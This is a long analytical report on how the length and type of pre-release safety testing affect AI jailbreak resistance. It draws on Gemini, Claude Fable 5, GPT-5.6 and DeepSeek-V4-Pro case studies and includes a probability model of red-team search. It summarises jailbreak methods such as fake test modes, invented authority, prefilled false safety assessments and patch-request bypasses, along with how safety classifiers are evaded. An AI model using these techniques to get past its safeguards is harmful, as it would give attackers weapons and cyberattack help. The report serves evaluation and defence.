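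### Gemini 2.5 Pro: Google's own comparison

An outside study that tests Gemini 2.5 Pro and an earlier Gemini Pro model with the same jailbreaks may exist, but none has turned up. Even large academic studies can easily leave out one of the models needed. Tseng and colleagues put 630 questions about 76 types of crime to 16 models, using up to ten attacks and more than 240,000 queries, but they included only Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro, not 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute may be able to make the comparison, since Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini, according to Fortune (2025), and shared 2.5 Pro with it after the launch. No published comparison by the institute has turned up either.

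The best available figures therefore come from Google. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes automated red teaming in which Gemini models attack the model under test through conversation, other Gemini models score its answers, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. In these tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke Google's rules on dangerous content 43.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 24.3 per cent of the time.

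That is a large improvement, the opposite of what we would expect if hurried testing had left the newer model easier to attack. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers adapt to each model, so the two models faced the same procedure but different prompts. Google also designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate predecessor was Gemini 2.0 Pro, not 1.5 Pro, and the report gives no figure for 2.0 Pro. Results for the smaller Flash models suggest that most of the improvement may have come before version 2.5. In the same test, the rate fell from 38.3 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 25.2 per cent for 2.0 Flash, then rose slightly to 26.9 per cent for 2.5 Flash. If the Pro models followed a similar pattern, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as easy to attack as 2.0 Pro.

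Google's standard safety tests, which measure how often a model breaks the rules without an attacker that adapts to its answers, also show that Flash became somewhat more permissive between versions 2.0 and 2.5. On English text, 2.0 Flash broke the rules 12.7 percentage points less often than 1.5 Flash, while 2.5 Flash broke them only 8.2 points less often than 1.5 Flash. In other languages, 2.0 Flash broke them 7.8 points less often than 1.5 Flash, but 2.5 Flash broke them 1.1 points more often. Google says that it trained the newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and that its reviewers found most of the flagged answers to be harmless or not seriously harmful. There are no corresponding figures for 2.0 Pro, so it isn't clear whether the Pro model changed in the same way.

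The results for images are mixed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the version released in March broke the rules on image prompts 0.8 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a May version 2.8 points less often. The later technical report gives an increase of 1.8 points but says none of the violations were egregious. That report appeared after Google had made the model generally available, so its figure probably describes a later version and is poor evidence about any testing Google did before the March launch.

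Jailbreaking a newer model can also be more dangerous even if it is no easier. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more detailed answers than Gemini 2.0 on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but that users could already get much of the same information by prompting the older model. If a jailbreak works equally often on both, the attacker gets a more useful answer from the newer one. This is a reason for stronger safeguards, but it isn't a jailbreak regression, and more safeguard testing would not have changed the information the model contained.

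### Gemini 2.5 Pro: reports from security vendors

The security vendor 0DIN rates Gemini 2.5 Pro as high risk on its public scoreboard, with a score of 51.0 per cent. 0DIN's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* page gives the older model 1.7 per cent. Taken literally, these scores would mean the newer model was thirty times as risky.

The two scores are not comparable. 0DIN calculated them from random samples of its attacks, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for 1.5 Pro. With samples this small, one may contain stronger attacks by chance. The scoreboard also lists 275 vulnerabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for 1.5 Pro, but these counts depend on how many attacks people have tried, and people may try more on a newer, more popular model.

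Other vendor reports don't compare the new model with its predecessor. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, listed seven findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of them critical. Such a list may help a company that wants to use the model, but it doesn't show whether the previous model had the same problems. Vendors also have a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses, because they sell ways to find or fix them. Their findings may still be correct, but they deserve less weight unless the vendor publishes the full set of attacks and runs it on both models.

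Gemini's filter settings are another source of error, because developers can choose how strictly Google's filters block harmful content. Tseng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro with the filters at two different levels and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the adjustable filters set to block nothing. If a tester left the filters on for an old model and turned them off for a new one, the new model could look much weaker even if its training had made it more resistant.

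A fair comparison can show that a newer model is worse, as one did for Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models would try to persuade someone of plainly harmful ideas, such as support for torture or mass murder. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 35 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in almost all of them. The test used direct requests, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. It also doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than the models before it.

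There is therefore no good evidence that hurried testing made Gemini 2.5 Pro easier to jailbreak. Nobody outside Google knows how long the company tested the model, and in the only usable comparison, it resisted attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It may be less resistant than Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the figures for the Flash models give some reason to check, but judging by those figures, any change is probably small.

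## How does the length of testing affect what it finds?

The effect of shortening safety testing depends on how hard a weakness is to find. Testers can find some weaknesses within days, and OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's weakness to image attacks that quickly. Other weaknesses take experts months to find, so a developer that cuts its testing to a week will probably miss them.

### Testing as a search

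Suppose a model has one particular weakness, and experts who look for it need *m* hours of work on average to find it. If every hour has the same chance of success, the probability that they find it within *T* hours is:

P = 1 − exp(−T/m)

The term exp(−T/m) is the probability that the experts fail to find the weakness in T hours. They have a 63 per cent chance of finding it within m hours and a 95 per cent chance within 3m hours.

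Five experts working 40 hours a week put in 200 hours in one week and 5,200 in 26 weeks. After launch, members of the public might spend 10,000 hours attacking the model. The table gives the chance of finding a weakness in each case, depending on how hard the weakness is to find. These inputs are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the public is as skilled as the experts.

| Average time needed to find the weakness | Experts, one week (200 hours) | Experts, 26 weeks (5,200 hours) | Public, after launch (10,000 hours) |
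|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 hours | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 hours | 9.5% | 93% | 99% |
| 20,000 hours | 1% | 23% | 39% |

If a weakness takes six hours to find, one week of testing is enough and another 25 weeks add almost nothing. If it takes 2,000 hours, cutting the testing from 26 weeks to one lowers the chance of finding it before launch from 93 to 9.5 per cent, and the public will almost certainly find it afterwards. If it takes 20,000 hours, the experts will probably miss it on either schedule. The cut matters most for weaknesses that take about 1,500 hours, where it lowers the chance from 97 to 12 per cent.

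A jailbreak that appears on launch day may still have been hard to find. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on a new model that day, they put in almost twice as many hours as five experts do in 26 weeks. Most of them will be less skilled than the experts and will find less per hour, but there may be many more than 10,000 of them.

### When an extra hour is worth more or less

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same every hour. In practice it often falls, because testers try their most promising attacks first. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a program could refine each attack on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 over up to three steps. More than half of its successes against each model came at the first step.

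The chance of finding a weakness also falls from week to week when testers don't know how hard it is to find. Suppose they think it is equally likely to take 6 hours or 2,000 hours. Their chance of finding it in the first week is 55 per cent. If they fail, they can be almost certain that it takes 2,000 hours, and their chance of finding it in the second week is 9.5 per cent.

Testers sometimes become more likely to find a weakness as they learn how a system works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Its experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half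 the time. Without that analysis, the two flaws would have seemed harmless to OpenAI. A difficult jailbreak can also need several steps that achieve nothing on their own, although these flaws were not jailbreaks in the usual sense.

The formula also assumes that the testers are suited to the search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a skilled tester can add. The researchers built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, most adapted from public sources. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

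Against xAI's Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks made up 6 per cent of the random combinations and 77 per cent of the expert's. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they made up 2 and 46 per cent. The expert's choices were about 12 times as productive on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. In the formula, a tester who is 12 times as productive has an m one-twelfth as large and can do in one week what would take the other tester 12 weeks, so the choice of testers can matter as much as the length of the window.

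However, the expert found few new kinds of weakness. The expert's attacks worked best in nearly the same fields as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). A low-effort automated search can therefore show a developer where its safeguards are weak, even if it produces fewer working attacks.

Testers who use the wrong material may never find a weakness, however long they search. OpenAI's clean recordings, for example, could not reveal GPT-4o's problems with background noise.

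By the formula, a suitable team that searches for 200 hours and finds nothing can be 95 per cent confident that any weakness of the kind it looked for would take at least about 67 hours to find on average. After 5,200 hours without success, that minimum rises to about 1,700 hours.

Software testers have a related method for judging how many bugs remain. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compares the search for bugs to an ecologist's search for new species. An ecologist who has seen most of the species in a survey many times has probably found nearly all the common ones, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

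Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next test finds something new is roughly the share of tests so far whose finding has appeared only once. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts, and 12 of them each expose a weakness that no other attempt exposed. The next attempt has about a 1.2 per cent chance of exposing a new weakness, so the team should expect to need about 83 more attempts to find one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the method to predict how quickly that chance would fall with further testing.

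A developer could publish such an estimate at launch, which would be more informative than the number of weeks it spent testing. The method works best when a program generates attacks at random, because the estimate relies on future attempts resembling past ones. It does not account for attacks that use a channel or technique nobody has tried.

### How long real jailbreaks take to find

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the best public figures on how much effort experts need to break a system's safeguards. The institute's testers took ten minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another, in both cases to get answers about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. The finished attacks worked about equally well. The better safeguards made the search for an attack about 40 times as long but did not prevent it from succeeding.

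Seven hours is still short compared with even a brief testing window. If experts took that long on average to find the jailbreak, two of them would have a 99 per cent chance of finding it in two days. Five would be practically certain to find it in a week, so another 25 weeks of testing would add almost nothing.

Less protected topics take even less time to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful content. He added that this difference can make a model look robust in its system card even though users post toxic answers from it soon after launch. Short testing does not explain why a company would release a model with a weakness that can be found in ten minutes. The company may not have looked for it, or may have decided not to give that topic stronger protection.

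These times are only a rough guide, as Davies acknowledged. Each comes from a single search, which is weak evidence about the average. If the formula holds, finding a jailbreak after seven hours is compatible with an average search time of anything from about 2 to 280 hours (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If the average were 280 hours, five experts would have only about an even chance of finding the jailbreak in a week.

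The institute's testers also have unusual advantages. The hours do not include the years they have spent learning to break other models, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. When they tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A company whose testers are less skilled or have less access may need much more than a week to find the same jailbreak.

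Automation can shorten the search further. In February 2026 the institute introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without an expert having to design each one. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search already costs as little as $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at $14,000 or more. These estimates assume the attacker already has the researchers' software. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so a better method might break the two stronger models for less.

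Davies thinks smarter models are not the main reason for better resistance, partly because of the results of a public competition in which people tried to attack a range of models. The UK AI Security Institute ran the competition with the security company Gray Swan and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands a language that the weaker classifier guarding it does not.

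The institute counts testing as part of the effort that makes safeguards strong, which supports the idea that testing matters. But it does not separate the effect of testing from that of building better defences, or compare models by how long they were tested.

### Many weaknesses instead of one

A real model has many weaknesses. The institute's review of 2025 mentions dozens that the institute found while testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards. With so many, testers can find one quickly and still miss the one that outsiders later publish.

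Suppose a model has 20 separate weaknesses, each of which takes 2,000 hours to find on average. Five experts would find their first after about 100 combined hours, because any of the 20 would count. They would find about two in one week and 18 or 19 in 26 weeks. If the developer fixed everything they found and the public then spent 10,000 hours on the model, the public would find about 18 more weaknesses after one week of expert testing, or one or two after 26 weeks.

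Longer testing makes a large difference, but even after 26 weeks of it, the public has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one jailbreak. A jailbreak found after launch is therefore poor evidence that the developer tested for too short a time, even when more testing would have made the model much safer. The number of separate jailbreaks that outsiders find, and the effort each one takes, would be better evidence.

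### A regression is easier to detect than a new jailbreak

Rerunning known attacks on the old and new models is much quicker than inventing new ones. The number of attempts that testers need to detect a regression depends on the two attack success rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of attempts on each model. The value 1.96 gives at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

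Franco measured success rates of 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1. A tester needs about 270 attempts on each model to tell these rates apart. If each attempt and its grading take one minute, and the developer runs ten at a time, all 540 attempts take less than an hour. Detecting the regression that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Instant, from about 2 to 12 per cent, would take only about 110 attempts per model. Detecting a rise of one percentage point, from 2.7 to 3.7 per cent, would take about 4,900 per model, which is still practical for an automated test.

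Grading mistakes increase the number of attempts needed. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judges on 600 answers. The graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other answers. With the same error rates, true success rates of 2.72 and 8.19 per cent would be measured as 4.3 and 8.4 per cent, so the tester would need about 560 attempts per model instead of 270. The attempts must also be reasonably independent, because running one attack 270 times with slightly different wording shows little about other attacks.

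Such tests can also show that a model has improved in one area and become worse in another. When Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, which a developer that tested only biology would have missed.

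The comparison covers only the attacks in the collection, and a developer that has trained its models to recognise particular prompts may get a result that makes them look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues rewrote published attacks because companies often block the exact wording of a well-known prompt while the method behind it still works. A good collection includes new versions of old methods. These take some time to write, but a developer can write them before the new model is ready.

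A week is plenty of time to compare a new model with its predecessor on known attacks. If a developer misses a large regression, it probably did not run the comparison or used a poor collection of attacks. Lack of time is a better explanation when the attack is new and hard to find.

### Fixing and retesting take calendar time

A developer can finish testing sooner by adding people. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing, across three campaigns, for the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Five experts would need about half a year to work that many hours, but 125 people could do it in a week.

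Some parts of testing are harder to shorten. In October 2024, the UK institute estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests that included some expert red teaming took one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming could take several weeks. The institute called doing rigorous work on tight pre-release schedules a key challenge. By these estimates, the testers who had less than a week with o3 had time for automated tests but not for full expert red teaming. However, the estimates are two years old, and automated attacks have improved since.

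To fix a weakness, the developer has to work out why the attack succeeded, change the model or its safeguards, and check that the change has not made the product refuse harmless requests. Testers then have to attack the new version, because the change may have stopped one form of the attack but not others. As with GPT-4, extra testers can't retest a fix until the developer has made it.

OpenAI and the UK institute worked in this way from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes of the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product's software, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further.

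The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off so many warnings while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. A single week of testing could have found some of the same vulnerabilities but would have left no time for several rounds of fixes.

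Some fixes are quick. Within one business day, OpenAI corrected the flaws that the American experts found in ChatGPT Agent. A developer can probably make a small software change or block a known attack within a week. Retraining a model or a classifier generally takes longer, and the new version needs another round of testing.

The case of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows that testers can find a weakness without being able to confirm that a fix works. The institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past the cybersecurity safeguards, even when the model was working through a long task with tools. If that was typical, three experts would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding such an attack in one working day. But the configuration problem then kept the institute from checking OpenAI's updates to the safeguards.

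OpenAI had other evidence that its changes worked. Its system card reports that outside red-teamers tested successive versions of the cybersecurity safeguards, and that later versions resisted the earlier attacks better. The launch configuration blocked every severe jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. But OpenAI describes the campaigns separately from the institute's work and does not report whether the final version blocked the institute's attack.

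The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says in a heading that the jailbreak "bypassed every safeguard". This was true of the version the institute attacked, on the requests OpenAI supplied. The institute had no evidence either way about the version OpenAI released.

A short delay could have settled the question, because the final check on GPT-5.5 needed days rather than months. Once the institute had a correctly configured version, it could have quickly rerun its original attack. If a new jailbreak also took six hours to find on average, the institute would have needed about 18 hours of expert work for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A failed check, however, would have led to another round of fixes.

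The strongest safeguards have taken much longer to build than any of these testing windows lasted. Timm and colleagues attribute the robustness of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced similar defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Developers can reuse such safeguards in later models, so a model that testers receive a week before its release may still benefit from a year of earlier fixes. A developer without comparable safeguards probably can't catch up by adding a few weeks of testing before launch.

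## Do models that were tested more heavily hold up better after launch?

If too little testing is the main cause of the jailbreaks that outsiders find, heavily tested models should have fewer or milder weaknesses after launch. Three releases from 2026 allow a rough check. Anthropic and OpenAI put unusual effort into testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro with a weakness that a few minutes of testing would have exposed.

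### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had evaluated. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, so its safeguards mattered a great deal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on protections against cyber misuse.

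Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages of protection. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a safety classifier, and their combined results determine whether to block the request. Most products then send blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic gave the newer model exploit-writing tasks without trying to evade the safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

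People who did try to evade them had little success. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the results:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
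| Trajectory Labs | Five days | One working exploit for the Firefox browser, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, later extended to tasks with several steps, but not to complete long tasks |

Anthropic also had a program attack the model over conversations of up to 400 turns, going back and trying again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attack success rate was 5.4 per cent for Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent for Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

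Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms together did thousands of hours of red teaming. Some of this work was hurried, however. The UK institute described its findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window" and warned that the time its jailbreaks had taken did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

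### The Amazon bypass

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its launch. The researchers gave the model code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it wrote patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is vulnerable. In one case, the model also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

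On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, three models it considered less capable (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

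Many outside experts agreed. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and she concluded that fixing bugs is what defenders need from such a model. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". It also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted but questioned whether national security was the real reason for these ones.

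The government took the bypass more seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named military intelligence users in China and Russia as a concern.

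AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* makes a more careful case for intervention. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If outsiders can easily break those safeguards, the public version could pose much of the risk that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

The evidence supports Anthropic's view of what Amazon obtained. If much weaker models can find the same flaws, an attacker would gain almost nothing by getting them from Fable 5. But the flaws in the code were known and mostly simple, so this comparison can't show whether the same request would have made Fable 5 find a flaw that weaker models miss, which is the ability the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

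Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this report is accurate, the government's specialists rated the safeguards more highly than Sacks did.

Testing for longer would probably not have prevented the dispute. Rewording a request takes seconds, and testers had spent thousands of hours on the model, so some may well have tried something similar without considering it a jailbreak. In a later explanation of its safeguards, Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a harmless use that its classifiers should allow. It describes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, but blocks many such requests as a precaution. Dawn quotes a person close to the company as saying that the US government had also tested Fable 5 and approved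 its release. After launch, the government changed how seriously it took this kind of output.

### What the fix cost

Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Moussouris was right about the side effects, though, because the classifier makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

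Fable 5 already blocked many harmless requests before this change. At launch, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that it rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." The safeguards can also block science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. The biology and chemistry classifiers were presumably responsible, rather than the cybersecurity ones.

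Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the government's right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Another reported jailbreak, besides Amazon's, came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives shortly after the launch. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Readers can't tell how much an attacker could gain from a headline such as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

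After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
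- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can set the final level above the calculated one but not below it.

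Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0 because other models could do the same things, even though the technique was extremely easy to use and Fortune had published it. If the bypass also helped Fable 5 find flaws that other models can't, the capability gain would no longer be zero, and the scores for ease of use and public availability would make the rating much worse.

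The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds to the world, which depends on what other tools exist. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes the overall score a poor measure of how well a developer tested its safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to CJS-0 because a competitor released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, even though Fable 5's had not improved. Breadth and discoverability are more useful here, since red teaming should leave fewer jailbreaks that are broad or easy to find. The proposal is also an early draft by a company with an interest in how people judge jailbreaks of its products.

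### GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks despite heavy testing

OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 more intensively than those of any earlier release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so this jailbreak, unlike some, did not make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks. OpenAI used the result to strengthen its defences, and the rate for this attack fell to zero.

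Four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. Access to the model was also limited for a period before its general release in July. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* attributes the limits to a US government decision.

The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its pre-launch testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

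As in its earlier tests for OpenAI, the institute could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. It also had the exact wording of the system's policy and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would have to guess why an attempt had failed, so work that took the institute hours could take them weeks.

But OpenAI's automated search and the private firms had not removed every jailbreak that a skilled team could find quickly. If such jailbreaks remained after 700,000 GPU hours and a month of red teaming, another few weeks of the same work would probably not remove them all. The institute had needed six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so the additional testing of GPT-5.6 did not obviously make the search much longer. The two times may not be comparable, because the safeguards differed and the institute's access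 may have differed too.

OpenAI's monitoring was also weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 80.6 per cent of high-risk content in cybersecurity and 94.8 per cent in biology. When OpenAI tested its models without the surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Any gain in robustness therefore came mostly from the safeguards. According to OpenAI, Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

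In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Sol and Fable 5 both withstood the attacks after launch, while a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards cost only $24. Sol's result is consistent with the UK institute's findings. The leaderboard's attacks did not adapt to the model's answers, whereas the institute's experts could see inside the safeguards and adjust each attempt.

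The trade publication Forkast points out that the government disabled Fable 5 but allowed the broad release of GPT-5.6, whose jailbreaks were potentially more severe. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were broader than Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, but OpenAI knew about them before launch and had tried to block them, while Amazon's bypass worked on a product the public was already using.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: a weakness that minutes of testing would have found

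Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every direct request. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak through DeepSeek's own service, and these succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Attacker's time |
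|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for the earlier V3.2, which poses as a developer's test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Invented claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| False safety assessment inserted at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers to harmful requests could be detailed and useful.

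The jailbreak for V3.2 was public, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. A developer that keeps a collection of known attacks could have found the problem within minutes. Even if the jailbreak worked only 98 per cent of the time, the chance that three independent attempts would all fail is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000.

The type of test mattered far more than its length. A team that used only direct requests could have tested V4-Pro for six months and still recorded a perfect score. A team that checked only whether V4-Pro was less safe than V3.2 might also have missed the weakness, because it seems to have carried over from V3.2.

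Struppek and colleagues did not investigate how DeepSeek tested V4-Pro. The company may have had no time for jailbreak tests, decided not to run them, or known about the weakness and released the model anyway. A lack of time is the least plausible explanation, because the tests would have taken so little of it.

Testing before release matters especially for V4-Pro because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 for all its users. DeepSeek can release a corrected version of V4-Pro, but it can't change the copies people already have, where the published jailbreak will keep working.

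### Is this a fair test of testing?

Counting jailbreaks alone would suggest that heavy testing achieves nothing, since all three models had at least one. Their severity differed a great deal.

| Model | Known testing before launch | Weakness | Breadth | Effort to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Thousands of hours of red teaming | Amazon's bypass, found after launch | Narrow, on current evidence | Probably small |
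| GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 GPU hours, and more than a month by four firms | The UK institute's jailbreaks, found before launch | Universal within cybersecurity | Often hours, for experts with privileged access |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Unknown | Jailbreak published for V3.2, found to work after launch | Universal in every field tested | 15 minutes, with no expertise |

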